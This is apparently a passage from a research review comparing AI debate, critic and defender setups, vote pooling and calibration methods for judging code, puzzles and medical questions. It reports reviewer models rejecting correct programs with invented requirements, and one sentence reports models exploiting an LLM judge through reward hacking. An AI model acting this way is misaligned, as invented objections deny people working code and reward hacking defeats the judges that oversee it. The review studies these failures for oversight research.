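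Opus became more selective. In Haiku's first step, rejections rose almost equally for wrong and correct patches, by 14 or 15 percentage points, although three unreadable verdicts at medium effort also counted as rejections. GPT-4o did worse than an equal rise, because asking it to explain and repair faults mostly led it to reject correct programs. Across the five models that Jin and Chen tested, 48% of the reasons given for rejecting correct programs were unsupported claims of faulty logic, and 14% were requirements that the model had invented.

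Reviewers also sometimes accepted a patch after finding its fault. Across all of Shen and colleagues' settings, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they had described the defect that made the patch wrong. Some of these acceptances may be defensible, because a model that checked the original requests judged that 32 of the 55 wrong patches had failed a test for behaviour the request did not require.

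### Adding an agent to check the objections

A defender could rebut false objections such as invented requirements. Qiu and Gill (2026) tested a similar setup in *Adversarial Review*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent reviewed a code change, and a second audited the review, challenging false objections and adding missed ones. Unlike a true defender, the second agent did not have to side with the code.

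At first, the reviewer and auditor together did worse than a single reviewer. On 100 real code changes, their F1 score, which measured how well their comments matched those of human reviewers, was 0.457, compared with 0.495 for the single reviewer. In one case, the auditor raised a real bug but backed down after a confident reply that cited no code. Qiu and Gill then required the reviewer to answer each challenge with evidence from the code and to drop any objection that the evidence refuted, and F1 rose to 0.533. They did not ask for confidence figures, so the result doesn't show whether the remaining objections would support a better estimate of success.

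## What the critic and the defender each add to a judge's verdict

When a judge's verdict improves after two agents argue, either agent may be responsible. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separated the critic's contribution from the defender's by showing a judge the same answers with different parts of the exchange removed. The critic was free to agree with the answer.

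### The same answers with and without each speaker

A strong model, the *proposer*, wrote an answer and defended it. The same model, acting as critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer and explained why. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the answer was right. The judge always saw the problem and the answer. Depending on the version, it also saw the proposer's speeches defending the answer, the critic's opening assessment, or a full debate, in which that assessment was followed by two rounds of speeches from both sides. Neither side could change its position.

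The tasks were 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judges could solve 13% to 65% of the problems on their own, and the stronger models could solve 61% to 74%.

The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong" verdicts. A judge that accepted everything would judge 60.8% of Claude Opus 4.6's puzzle answers correctly but would score only 0.378. The judges' scores come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by the same researchers, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026). The critic's scores are calculated from the paper's counts of the critic's correct and incorrect decisions.

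| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Critic's own verdict | Judge: answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
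| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

For the first three pairs of models, the judge scored 0.14 to 0.16 higher after a full debate than after hearing only the proposer's defence. The other two pairs showed no significant difference.

### A critic that is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic has a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to classify answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

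The table is consistent with the requirement that the critic be better than the judge. In the three pairs that gained, the critic's own verdicts scored 0.12 to 0.2 higher than the unaided judge's, and the judge scored within 0.03 of the critic after reading the critic's opening. The gpt-oss critic was worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was about as good as its judge. Every critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage did not predict which pairs gained.

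The critic's opening also passes the test for a uniform shift. The next table shows how much the judge's acceptance rate changed when it saw the opening with the answer instead of the answer alone. If we again count acceptance as high confidence, AUROC changes by half the difference between the two columns.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +12 points | −21 points | +0.16 |
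| Opus 4.5 | +33 points | +9 points | +0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +2 points | −35 points | +0.18 |
| gpt-oss-20B | +1 point | +5 points | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3 points | −1 point | +0.02 |

Opus 4.5 benefited mainly from the critic agreeing that right answers were right. It rejected about 35% of right answers on its own, but only about 1% with the critic's opening. A critic that must always find fault could not have helped in this way.

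The size of the gain depends on the judge and its instructions. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that also played proposer and critic, the unaided judge's score rose from 0.66 to 0.80. The score with the critic's opening stayed at 0.85, so the critic added only 0.05. A system that uses copies of one model in every role would therefore probably benefit much less than the main results suggest. A simpler prompt that omitted several instructions to be sceptical raised the 35B judge's unaided score to 0.75 and halved the advantage of full debate over the proposer's defence, from 0.14 to 0.07.

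### Checking an objection or repeating it

In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that no tree could have. The unaided judge tried the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic explained how to calculate the smallest possible total. The judge redid the calculation, then made a new test with three nodes and a requested total of 3. It found that the program would build a tree with a total of 5, so it rejected the program.

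By contrast, the gpt-oss judge dismissed a correct objection. The critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

To see how common each behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' *correct* verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking.

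| Judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing checked much less once a critic had spoken. No person verified the reviewer's labels, but a drop from 67% to 16% is too large to explain by a few labelling errors. The drop in checking may not have caused the lack of improvement, though. Those two judges also had critics with little or no advantage, so even careful checking might not have helped them. With only five pairs of models, the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge's checking from that of the critic's advantage.

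Results in the forum post also cast doubt on how independent the successful judges were. The post reports the judges' recall, the share of answers they labelled correctly, without explaining how it combined right and wrong answers. For Qwen3.5-35B, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues write that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". This can be consistent with the high checking rates, which cover only correct verdicts. The critic also made its mistakes on harder questions, where the judge would have done worse anyway. A commenter pointed out that models from one family may share blind spots, and none of the experiments paired a critic with a judge from another family.

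If the judge only copies the critic, a system could use the critic's verdict and skip the judge. The Qwen3.5-122B critic scored 0.86 by itself, slightly higher than its judge scored with any version of the exchange. The gpt-oss judge was more useful because it scored 0.77 or above even with input from a critic that scored 0.73, so it did not repeat all of the critic's mistakes.

A weak judge can also do worse after hearing arguments. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program, and GPT-5-nano judged both. When both programs were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after the two copies debated and 62% of the time after each had argued separately for its own program. The researchers first thought the judge had assumed that one of two confident opponents must be right. They later attributed the result more to ambiguous problems and faulty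 tests.

### What the defender added

Further argument changed little once the judge had seen the critic's opening. In the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. Elasky and colleagues conclude that one independent critique provides most of the benefit with less computation.

One reason may be that these critics left the defender little to correct. In four of the five pairs, the critic objected to only 1% to 5% of the right answers. Its more common mistake was agreeing with a wrong answer, which a defender can't fix.

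The defender had more false objections to answer in the smaller Qwen pair, whose critic objected to about 16% of the right answers. The later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection. The judge's rejections of right answers fell from 17% to 12%, but its rejections of wrong answers also fell, from 68% to 57%. The speeches led the judge to dismiss true objections as well as false ones, so it got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

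The proposer's defence had a similar effect when there was no critic. With the defence, the Opus 4.5 judge accepted 96% of the right puzzle answers, up from 65%, and 70% of the wrong ones, up from 41%. Both rates rose by about 30 points, so the defence made the judge more likely to accept an answer without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones.

This makes consultancy, the researchers' term for the version with only the proposer's defence, a weak baseline. Elasky and colleagues count the gpt-oss pair as a success on a set of maths problems because full debate scored 0.746 and consultancy scored 0.682, but the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer.

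These results don't prove that a defender is useless, because the later rounds contained speeches from both sides and so didn't test a defender's reply alone. The critic had also chosen its position, whereas many proposed systems require the critic to attack every draft.

The research group Arcadia Alignment tested that stricter arrangement in 2026, forbidding the critic to admit that an answer was right and the defender to admit that it was wrong. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge then gave a probability that the solution was right. The researchers calculated how often they would end up with a right solution if they drew several at random and kept the one the judge gave the highest probability.

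On programming problems, choosing the judge's favourite without any critique lowered accuracy, because the judge preferred some convincing but wrong programs. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding the defender's reply raised accuracy further. The reply also helped on grid puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. Giving the proposer the same amount of extra thinking did not reproduce the gains on programming and puzzles.

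The two experiments may have produced different results about the defender because their critics behaved differently. A critic that objects to every solution gives the judge many false objections, which a defender then needs to rebut. A critic that is allowed to agree can leave most right answers alone. The experiments also used different judges and measured different outcomes, and 28 questions are too few to settle the matter. A direct test would vary only whether the critic is allowed to agree, and compare how much the defender's reply helps the judge in each case.

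A defender might also be more useful during training, but Elasky and colleagues did not study training. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models trained directly on a language-model judge's scores learned to exploit the judge in every setup, and debate could counteract this on the tasks tested.

### Was it a debate, and did the score favour it?

A commenter on the forum post objected that a critic free to choose its side "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help. The researchers agreed that their format was not adversarial and said they also wanted to test one in which only one side could win. Their results are therefore better evidence for getting a second opinion than for making two agents oppose each other.

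The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject in more equal numbers, which it does. If half the answers are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them and about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Debate could then appear to help only because it makes the judge reject more.

The researchers replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge accepted 79.0% of answers after a debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of 0.011, while the actual difference was 0.14. They also recalculated the results with *Youden's J*, which is zero for any judge that guesses at random:

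$$J = \Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - \Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Debate's advantage over consultancy remained significant for all three pairs that had gained, and ordinary accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. These results answer the objection about the score, but the comparison is still with consultancy.

### Token probabilities in the two roles

A system might also use the probabilities of the words in each agent's argument as a measure of confidence when deciding how far to trust it. Results from the essay-scoring debates of Keramati and colleagues suggest that this works better for the agent arguing in favour (the Constructor) than for the critic (the Auditor). The AUROC for detecting severe faults was 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor. The average correlation between confidence and another model's ratings of argument quality was 0.34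 for the Constructor and 0.18 for the Auditor.

*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with the roles renamed Advocate and Skeptic. This is probably not an independent replication, because both papers use the same models and essay collections, and the Advocate's AUROCs of 0.849 and 0.759 on the two collections average exactly 0.804. The Skeptic's AUROCs of 0.638 and 0.630 likewise average 0.634.

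The second paper offers an explanation for the difference. The Advocate often exaggerated an essay's strengths or invented evidence, and such inventions may contain words that the model gives low probability. The Skeptic's most common fault was to discuss the placeholders that replaced names in the essays, although it had been told to ignore them. A model can break that kind of rule using predictable words. A critic that invents bugs might therefore produce more low-probability words than one that discusses placeholders, and the difference between the Advocate and the Skeptic may not carry over to other tasks.

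The most informative signal also differed between essay collections. For severe faults in the Advocate's arguments, it was the highest probability among the first three tokens in one collection and the median probability among the first five in the other. Researchers running a new test should therefore choose the signal in advance.

### From a better verdict to a better confidence figure

A judge can sort answers well and still be poorly calibrated if it attaches the wrong percentages to its verdicts. The gpt-oss judge, for example, gave 0.99 to its mistake. Elasky and colleagues do not report testing whether the judges' stated confidence matched their accuracy.

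However, better verdicts provide better material for recalibration. If we treat a rejection as a standing objection, Youden's J is the difference $a - b$ from the earlier Bayesian model. Anyone with marked answers can then replace "accepted" and "rejected" with the share of answers in each group that were right. The following figures come from the larger Qwen pair's results on code, where about 74% of all answers were right. The Brier score uses each group's share as the confidence for every answer in that group.

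| What the judge saw | Right if accepted | Right if rejected | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% | 34% | 0.17 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 90% | 16% | 0.10 |
| Full debate | 89% | 16% | 0.11 |

Assigning 74% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.19. The critic's opening therefore greatly changes the confidence a recalibrated system could state, and the later speeches barely change it.

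If only half the answers were right and the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, an accepted answer would be right about 76% of the time, not 90%. Even when 90% of accepted answers are right, a plain verdict gives them all the same confidence. To identify the wrong ones, the judge would have to grade its confidence and give them lower scores than the other accepted answers.

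## Debate compared with pooling and cross-checking on exam questions

A system can assign graded confidence without debate by collecting several answers and counting how many agree. If four of five agents choose the same option, the system can report 80% confidence. A critic and a defender are worth using only if their exchange shows more about which answers are wrong than the same number of separate answers would.

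### A critic on medical questions

*When Agents Disagree* (Bhoyar, 2026), a master's project at San José State University, tested a system with a critic but no defender. One stage proposed hypotheses from retrieved evidence, a second attacked them, and a third verified them independently. All three could search medical papers in PubMed, hospital records in MIMIC-III, and explanations of MedQA questions, which are multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

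On MedQA questions and prompts based on hospital records, the system had a lower Brier score and ECE than a general-purpose language model and a model fine-tuned for medicine. Accuracy stayed about the same. The project's abstract doesn't give the size of these improvements, so they could be smaller than recalibration would achieve. The comparison also doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because the system added retrieval and verification too. If the searchable explanations covered the test questions, the system could have looked up the answers.

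### Two-phase verification and score-weighted fusion

Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, used self-checking instead of argument. Four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered as specialists in lung disease, heart disease, neurology and gastroenterology. There was no critic, defender or judge, and the specialists didn't see each other's answers. Each one went through *two-phase verification*:

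1. The specialist answers the exam question, explains its reasoning and states a confidence $C$.
2. The model turns the factual claims in the explanation into four short questions.
3. It answers these questions without seeing the explanation.
4. It answers them again with the explanation in view.
5. A program compares the two sets of answers. The share of questions on which they differ is the inconsistency $I$.

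The specialist's *S-score* is its stated confidence, reduced in proportion to the inconsistency:

$$S = C(1-I)$$

A specialist with 90% confidence and one inconsistent pair of answers out of four gets 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The method can catch a claim that the model made up to support its answer and doesn't repeat when asked separately, but it can't catch a false claim that the model repeats.

The comparison of answers is also crude. Two answers count as consistent if they share more than 40% of the distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "the". "The drug raises blood pressure" and "The drug lowers blood pressure" share three of five words, so they would count as consistent despite contradicting each other.

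*Score-weighted fusion* adds up the S-scores behind each option and picks the option with the highest total. If all four specialists agree, the system's confidence is the highest of their S-scores. Otherwise it is

$$\hat{C} = v\,\bar{S} + (1-v)\,S_{\min}$$

where $v$ is the share of specialists who chose the winning option, and $\bar{S}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the average and lowest S-scores among them. Suppose two specialists choose B with scores of 0.675 and 0.45, one chooses A with 0.9, and one chooses C with 0.225. B wins with a total of 1.125, and the confidence is 0.5 × 0.5625 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.51.

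Under this formula, disagreement among the specialists may not lower the reported confidence at all. If one specialist chooses A with a score of 0.9 and the other three choose B with 0.225 each, A wins on total score, 0.9 to 0.675. Because A has only one supporter, its average and lowest scores are both 0.9, so the system reports 90% confidence in an answer that three of its four specialists rejected.

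### What verification and extra agents each added

The main test used 250 MedQA questions, most of them chosen because the specialists disagreed on them, so the results apply to hard cases rather than to the whole exam.

| System | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 90% | 0.355 | 0.574 |
| One specialist with verification | 54.4% | 42% | 0.178 | 0.556 |
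| Four specialists | 57.2% | 91% | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four specialists with verification | 59.2% | 57% | 0.091 | 0.630 |

The full system reduced ECE by 74%. Martinez attributes the better calibration to verification and the better discrimination to the use of several agents. The figures support the first claim. Verification halved a single specialist's ECE without improving AUROC, much as lowering every confidence score by the same amount would. It also overcorrected, leaving the specialist underconfident by 12 points.

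The second claim is less well supported. Going from one specialist to four raised AUROC by only 0.013, and adding verification to the four raised it by another 0.043, so most of the gain required both the extra specialists and verification. The 95% confidence intervals for one specialist (0.53 to 0.62) and the full system (0.56 to 0.70) also overlap.

Pooling answers without verification didn't clearly improve accuracy either. The single specialist in the table is the lung specialist, the least accurate of the four on these questions. The specialists averaged 57.2% accuracy working alone, the same as when they voted together.

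The choice of questions may also partly explain the low ECE. Martinez ran the full system on three other sets, including two from MedMCQA, whose short questions mostly test factual recall.

| Question set | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 100 questions | 59.0% | 55% | 0.098 | 0.645 |
| MedQA, 250 questions | 59.2% | 57% | 0.091 | 0.630 |
| MedMCQA, 100 questions | 50.0% | 55% | 0.237 | 0.518 |
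| MedMCQA, 250 questions | 44.0% | 55% | 0.176 | 0.594 |

Average confidence was between 55% and 57% on every set, while accuracy varied by 15 points. Calibration was best where accuracy happened to be close to that level. On questions that the model usually gets right, the same procedure might make it badly underconfident.

Verification can also make answers worse. On the larger MedMCQA set, adding it to the four specialists lowered accuracy from 46.8% to 44.0%. A specialist that reasons consistently from a false premise keeps a high S-score and can outweigh a correct majority.

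### Fusing the confidence of two debaters

A debate between two models produces four answers, each with its own confidence, because both models answer before and after reading the other's reasoning. Elahi and colleagues tested two ways of combining these into one answer and one confidence figure. They used 30 pairs of open models and five question sets, none of them specifically medical. The models had no fixed roles such as critic or defender.

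In *weighted stream voting*, a form of soft voting, each of the four answers adds to its option's score according to its confidence and a weight fitted to marked questions. In *confidence-gated fusion*, each model keeps its second answer only if the debate raised its confidence by more than a fitted threshold. Bayes' rule then combines the two remaining answers. The formulas are simplest with odds, $o = c/(1-c)$, so that 80% confidence means odds of 4. If the models agree, with odds $o_1$ and $o_2$, the combined confidence is

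$$c = \frac{o_1o_2}{1+o_1o_2}$$

Two models that agree at 80% therefore produce a combined confidence of 94%. If they disagree, the more confident answer wins. When that answer has odds $o_1$, the combined figure is

$$c = \frac{o_1}{o_1+o_2}$$

With 80% against 60%, the odds are 4 and 1.5, and 4 / (4 + 1.5) gives 73%. The second formula assumes that exactly one model is right, but on a question with four options both can be wrong.

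Both formulas also treat the models' answers as independent evidence, which is hard to justify after each has read the other's reasoning. Elahi and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the combined log-odds, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, by a discount $w$ fitted to marked questions. The two answers count as fully independent at $w = 1$, while at $w = 0.5$ two models that agree at 80% produce a combined 80%, the same confidence as either model alone.

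The median fitted discount was 0.65, which turns the 94% in the first example into 86%. The discount reduced average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated their confidence. It left the ranking of answers almost unchanged. The discount corrects overconfidence from any source, so its size doesn't measure exactly how much evidence the models shared.

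To find out whether the debate itself helped, the researchers also fused the models' first answers, without any exchange between the models. They measured discrimination by the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a system discards its least confident ones. The table shows confidence-gated fusion's median lead on this measure across the 30 pairs.

| Confidence signal | Lead over the better single model | Lead over fusion without debate |
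|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 6.1 points | 0.08 points |
| Stated confidence | 4.7 points | 0.45 points |

Pooling two models' confidence was useful, and having them debate first added very little, although Elahi and colleagues call fusion without debate "substantially less effective". Only the lead of 0.45 points was statistically significant.

That comparison combines all five question sets, so it could hide a benefit on exams. Debate raised the F1 score by 4.4 points on college-level exam questions and lowered it by 3.3 to 8.2 points on the other four sets. With stated confidence, ordinary debate also had a better recalibrated Brier score on the exam questions (0.214) than weighted voting (0.219) or gated fusion (0.223).

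### When agreement comes from talking

Suppose five agents split two, two and one when they answer alone, but four of them agree after a discussion. The largest vote share has doubled from 40% to 80%, perhaps only because two agents copied another agent. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAGE-CAL, a method designed to account for this possibility.

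Researchers tested groups of agents on five general benchmarks, none of them medical, and varied who could read whose answers. The share of agents voting for an answer sometimes understated how likely it was to be right. When agents solved school maths problems independently, they tended to make different mistakes, so even an answer with a modest plurality was usually right. Vote share was too high a measure of confidence when agents answered TruthfulQA questions in a chain, where each could influence the next.

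CAGE-CAL represents a group of agents as a graph. Each node holds an agent's confidence, its answer and whether it agreed with the plurality. Links show which agents could read each other's answers and how often two agents were right or wrong together on similar training questions. The method builds a second graph from a run in which the same agents answered alone. A neural network trained on questions with known answers then compares the two graphs and estimates the probability that the plurality's answer is right.

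The following figures are averages over the five benchmarks. The recalibration method is the one that gave the lowest ECE.

| Confidence signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.180 | 0.728 |
| Vote share, recalibrated | 0.070 | 0.726 |
| Network of the actual discussion only | 0.070 | 0.813 |
| The same, with the independent run added | 0.068 | 0.819 |
| Full CAGE-CAL | 0.056 | 0.836 |

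Recalibration removed most of the ECE but, as expected, did not improve discrimination. CAGE-CAL improved both, but its central idea, the comparison with the independent run, raised AUROC by only 0.006. Most of the improvement came from the detailed description of the discussion. Some may also come from recognising difficult types of question, since the method uses the content of the answers and the agents' record on similar questions. The largest improvement was on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of very different tasks.

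In a related experiment on MedQA, Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, examined whether agents that chose the same answer also gave compatible reasons. In their illustration, three agents correctly recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give incompatible accounts of how it works. In the experiment, three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered 500 questions, then read each other's answers and responded once.

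After the exchange, contradictions among agreeing agents fell from 10.4% to 3.5% of matched reasoning steps, but the similarity score of their explanations also fell slightly, from 0.801 to 0.787. The agents may have stopped contradicting each other without settling on a common reason. These figures leave out the 15% of questions on which no two agents agreed after the exchange. If all of those are counted as contradictory, the contradiction rate rises instead of falling. In a critic-and-defender system, a judge should therefore be careful about taking silence as a sign that the defender has answered an objection.

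### Deciding when to ask a person

Some systems use confidence only to decide whether to act on an answer or pass the question to a person. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, designed a rule that makes this decision after each round of a debate. Three different models debated for up to four rounds, again without fixed roles, and gave a probability for each option. The system averaged these probabilities, then looked up the $k$ most similar past debates with known answers. If a share $\hat{q}$ of those ended correctly, the rule calculates a cautious estimate:

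$$L = \hat{q} - b - \sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal{K}|/\delta)}{2k}}$$

Here $b$ allows for differences between the past debates and the current one. The last term allows for chance, where $T$ is the number of rounds, $|\mathcal{K}|$ is the number of values of $k$ the rule tries, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the estimate is too high. In these experiments the last term was 0.08 for 512 past debates and 0.15 for 128. If 97% of 512 similar debates ended correctly and $b$ is 0.02, the estimate is 0.87. The system acts if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it continues the debate for up to four rounds, then defers to a person.

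The threshold comes from a *budget*, which is the largest share of all questions on which the user will accept a wrong action. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with up to ten options, the system acted on 71% of questions and was right on 93.9% of those. A simple cut-off on the averaged probability, adjusted to act on the same number of questions, was right on 93.8%. On the other three main benchmarks, the simple cut-off was also within half a point of the new rule.

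Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their rule's advantage is that it sets the threshold in advance from a stated budget. But the budgets in the main test were very loose. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the budget allowed wrong actions on 22% of questions, while a system that acted on every final answer would have been wrong on only about 5%. The budget exceeded the overall error rate on every benchmark, so a system that never deferred would also have met it.

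### Debate against a vote

Voting can improve accuracy even if discussion doesn't improve any agent's answers. If three agents are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, a majority is right 64.8% of the time. Wang and Yang credit Choi and colleagues (2025) with a proof that debate behaves as a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. On this account, another round of debate doesn't make an agent more likely to be right on average, and the gains come from the vote. If the agents copy each other, their errors are no longer independent and the majority's advantage shrinks.

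The proof applies to a mathematical model of debate, and real agents sometimes learn from each other. In the act-or-defer experiment, one baseline acted on every MMLU-Pro question in the first round, presumably before the agents had read each other's answers, and was right 80% of the time. After four rounds, accuracy was about 84%. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, it rose from about 63% to 72%. These gains exceed what averaging the first answers achieved, but they took up to four times as many answers.

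Logic puzzles provide stronger evidence for debate. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), three agents had to work out which characters always told the truth, always lied or could do either. On puzzles with four characters, a majority vote on the agents' first proposals solved 17%, and a vote after debate solved 69%. A supervisor model broke any ties after the debate, which may have inflated the second figure. But tie-breaking doesn't explain why the agents' own average accuracy rose from 35% to 77%.

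Agents in these puzzles can prove each other wrong by pointing to a contradiction, whereas settling a disputed medical fact may require outside evidence. The agents also discussed the characters one at a time, so each agent had about ten turns instead of one. Wu and colleagues did not test whether an agent working alone for ten turns would improve as much.

Weak agents rarely resisted a wrong majority. When most of the group was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34% of the time and the smaller Flash-Lite only 4%. Adding a second full debate pass or showing agents each other's confidence had no significant effect on accuracy. Recalibration can still improve calibration when agents share their confidence. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), Platt scaling consistently lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the debate's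 final round.

### Which comparisons used equal compute

Extra agents and extra rounds give a system more chances to find the right answer. A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of computation, but few of these experiments did.

| Comparison | Use of the models | Equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Martinez: one specialist with verification, or four without | 4 calls each | In calls, but not in time (207 minutes against 464) |
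| Martinez: full system, or one specialist | 16 calls against 1 | No |
| Elahi and colleagues: fusion with debate, or without | Two rounds of answers against one | No |
| Huang and colleagues: CAGE-CAL, or recalibrated vote share | CAGE-CAL needs an extra independent run | No |
| Wang and colleagues: cautious estimate, or simple cut-off | Up to four rounds each | Roughly |
| Wu and colleagues: after debate, or before | About ten turns per agent against one | No |

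With four calls each, verification produced the lower ECE (0.178 against 0.336), and four specialists produced the higher AUROC (0.587 against 0.556).

A system can use less computation by debating only some questions. *iMAD* (2025) uses a classifier to predict from one agent's answer and self-criticism whether a debate would help. When trained without a penalty for poor calibration, the classifier skipped more errors that debate could have fixed, and it sent more questions to debate when the answer was already right or debate could not correct it.

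Martinez names the most important missing comparison, which is to use every model call to draw an independent answer from a single model. For the full system, that would mean drawing 16 answers to each question and using their level of agreement as the confidence. To test a critic and a defender, researchers could count the calls in the full exchange, draw the same number of independent answers, and compare the two confidence signals after recalibration. If the exchange had no advantage in AUROC or Brier score, the argument would have added nothing beyond the benefit of extra answers.

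## Opposing agents on open clinical tasks

Open clinical tasks don't come with a list of possible answers, as exam questions do. A system has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and which diagnoses to consider, then explain its conclusion with suitable hedges. A direct test of the critic-and-defender design would score answers for both accuracy and hedging before and after the two agents argued over them, for instance on HealthBench's hedging theme. The clinical systems described here each include some of the roles, but most of their results concern only accuracy.

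### A panel with a challenger

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One of them, "Dr. Challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it. None of the five has the job of defending that diagnosis.

Microsoft reported in 2025 that the system, running on OpenAI's o3, correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Practising physicians averaged 20%, but they worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines. The o3 model alone got about 79%, which is a better baseline for judging the panel. A cheaper configuration of the panel got 80%, nearly the same as o3 alone, and spent about 70% less on tests. These figures cover the accuracy and cost of the whole panel, and don't measure what Dr. Challenger contributed or whether the panel's confidence was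 calibrated.

### An optional devil's advocate

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test of a critic, in a system that runs on a hospital's own computers. A physician agent interviews a simulated patient, requests examinations, blood tests and scan reports, and submits a diagnosis with an explanation after at most ten turns. The main test used 551 cases from hospital records, each with one of seven conditions such as appendicitis or pneumonia.

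The critic ran on MedGemma, a medical language model. It read the physician agent's list of possible diagnoses and pointed out weaknesses and dangerous alternatives. The physician agent then decided what to submit, so it judged its own work. There was no defender agent. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it, a difference of about seven cases. The critic gave no overall benefit, though it showed some for pneumonia, the condition with the lowest accuracy.

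This is only weak evidence against critics. The physician agent could choose whether to consult the critic, so the experiment measured the effect of having a critic available, not the effect of receiving criticism in every case. The result also depends on whether MedGemma was better than the physician agent at judging diagnoses, since Elasky and colleagues found gains only when the critic was better than the judge.

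Accuracy scores can also miss a critic's benefit. If a critic left every diagnosis unchanged but led the physician agent to hedge the wrong ones, the answers would become more useful while accuracy stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues removed the critic before they measured confidence and hedging, so their results don't rule this out.

### Hedges that predicted errors

Without the critic, Zhang and colleagues compared several signals of confidence. They ran the system five times on each case and measured how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning. They also counted hedges in the explanations, using a list of 35 words such as "may", "possible" and "suggest". For an explanation with $k$ words and $h$ hedges, the certainty score is

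$$S = 1 - \frac{h}{k+1}$$

An explanation of 99 words with three hedges therefore scores 0.97. The table gives the AUROC of each signal for the 499 cases with a correct diagnosis and the 52 with a wrong one.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the five diagnoses | 0.860 |
| Scarcity of hedges in the explanation | 0.792 |
| Similarity of the five explanations | 0.785 |
| Token probability of the diagnosis | 0.747 |
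| Share of medical terms in the diagnosis | 0.674 |
| Share of medical terms in the explanation | 0.426 |

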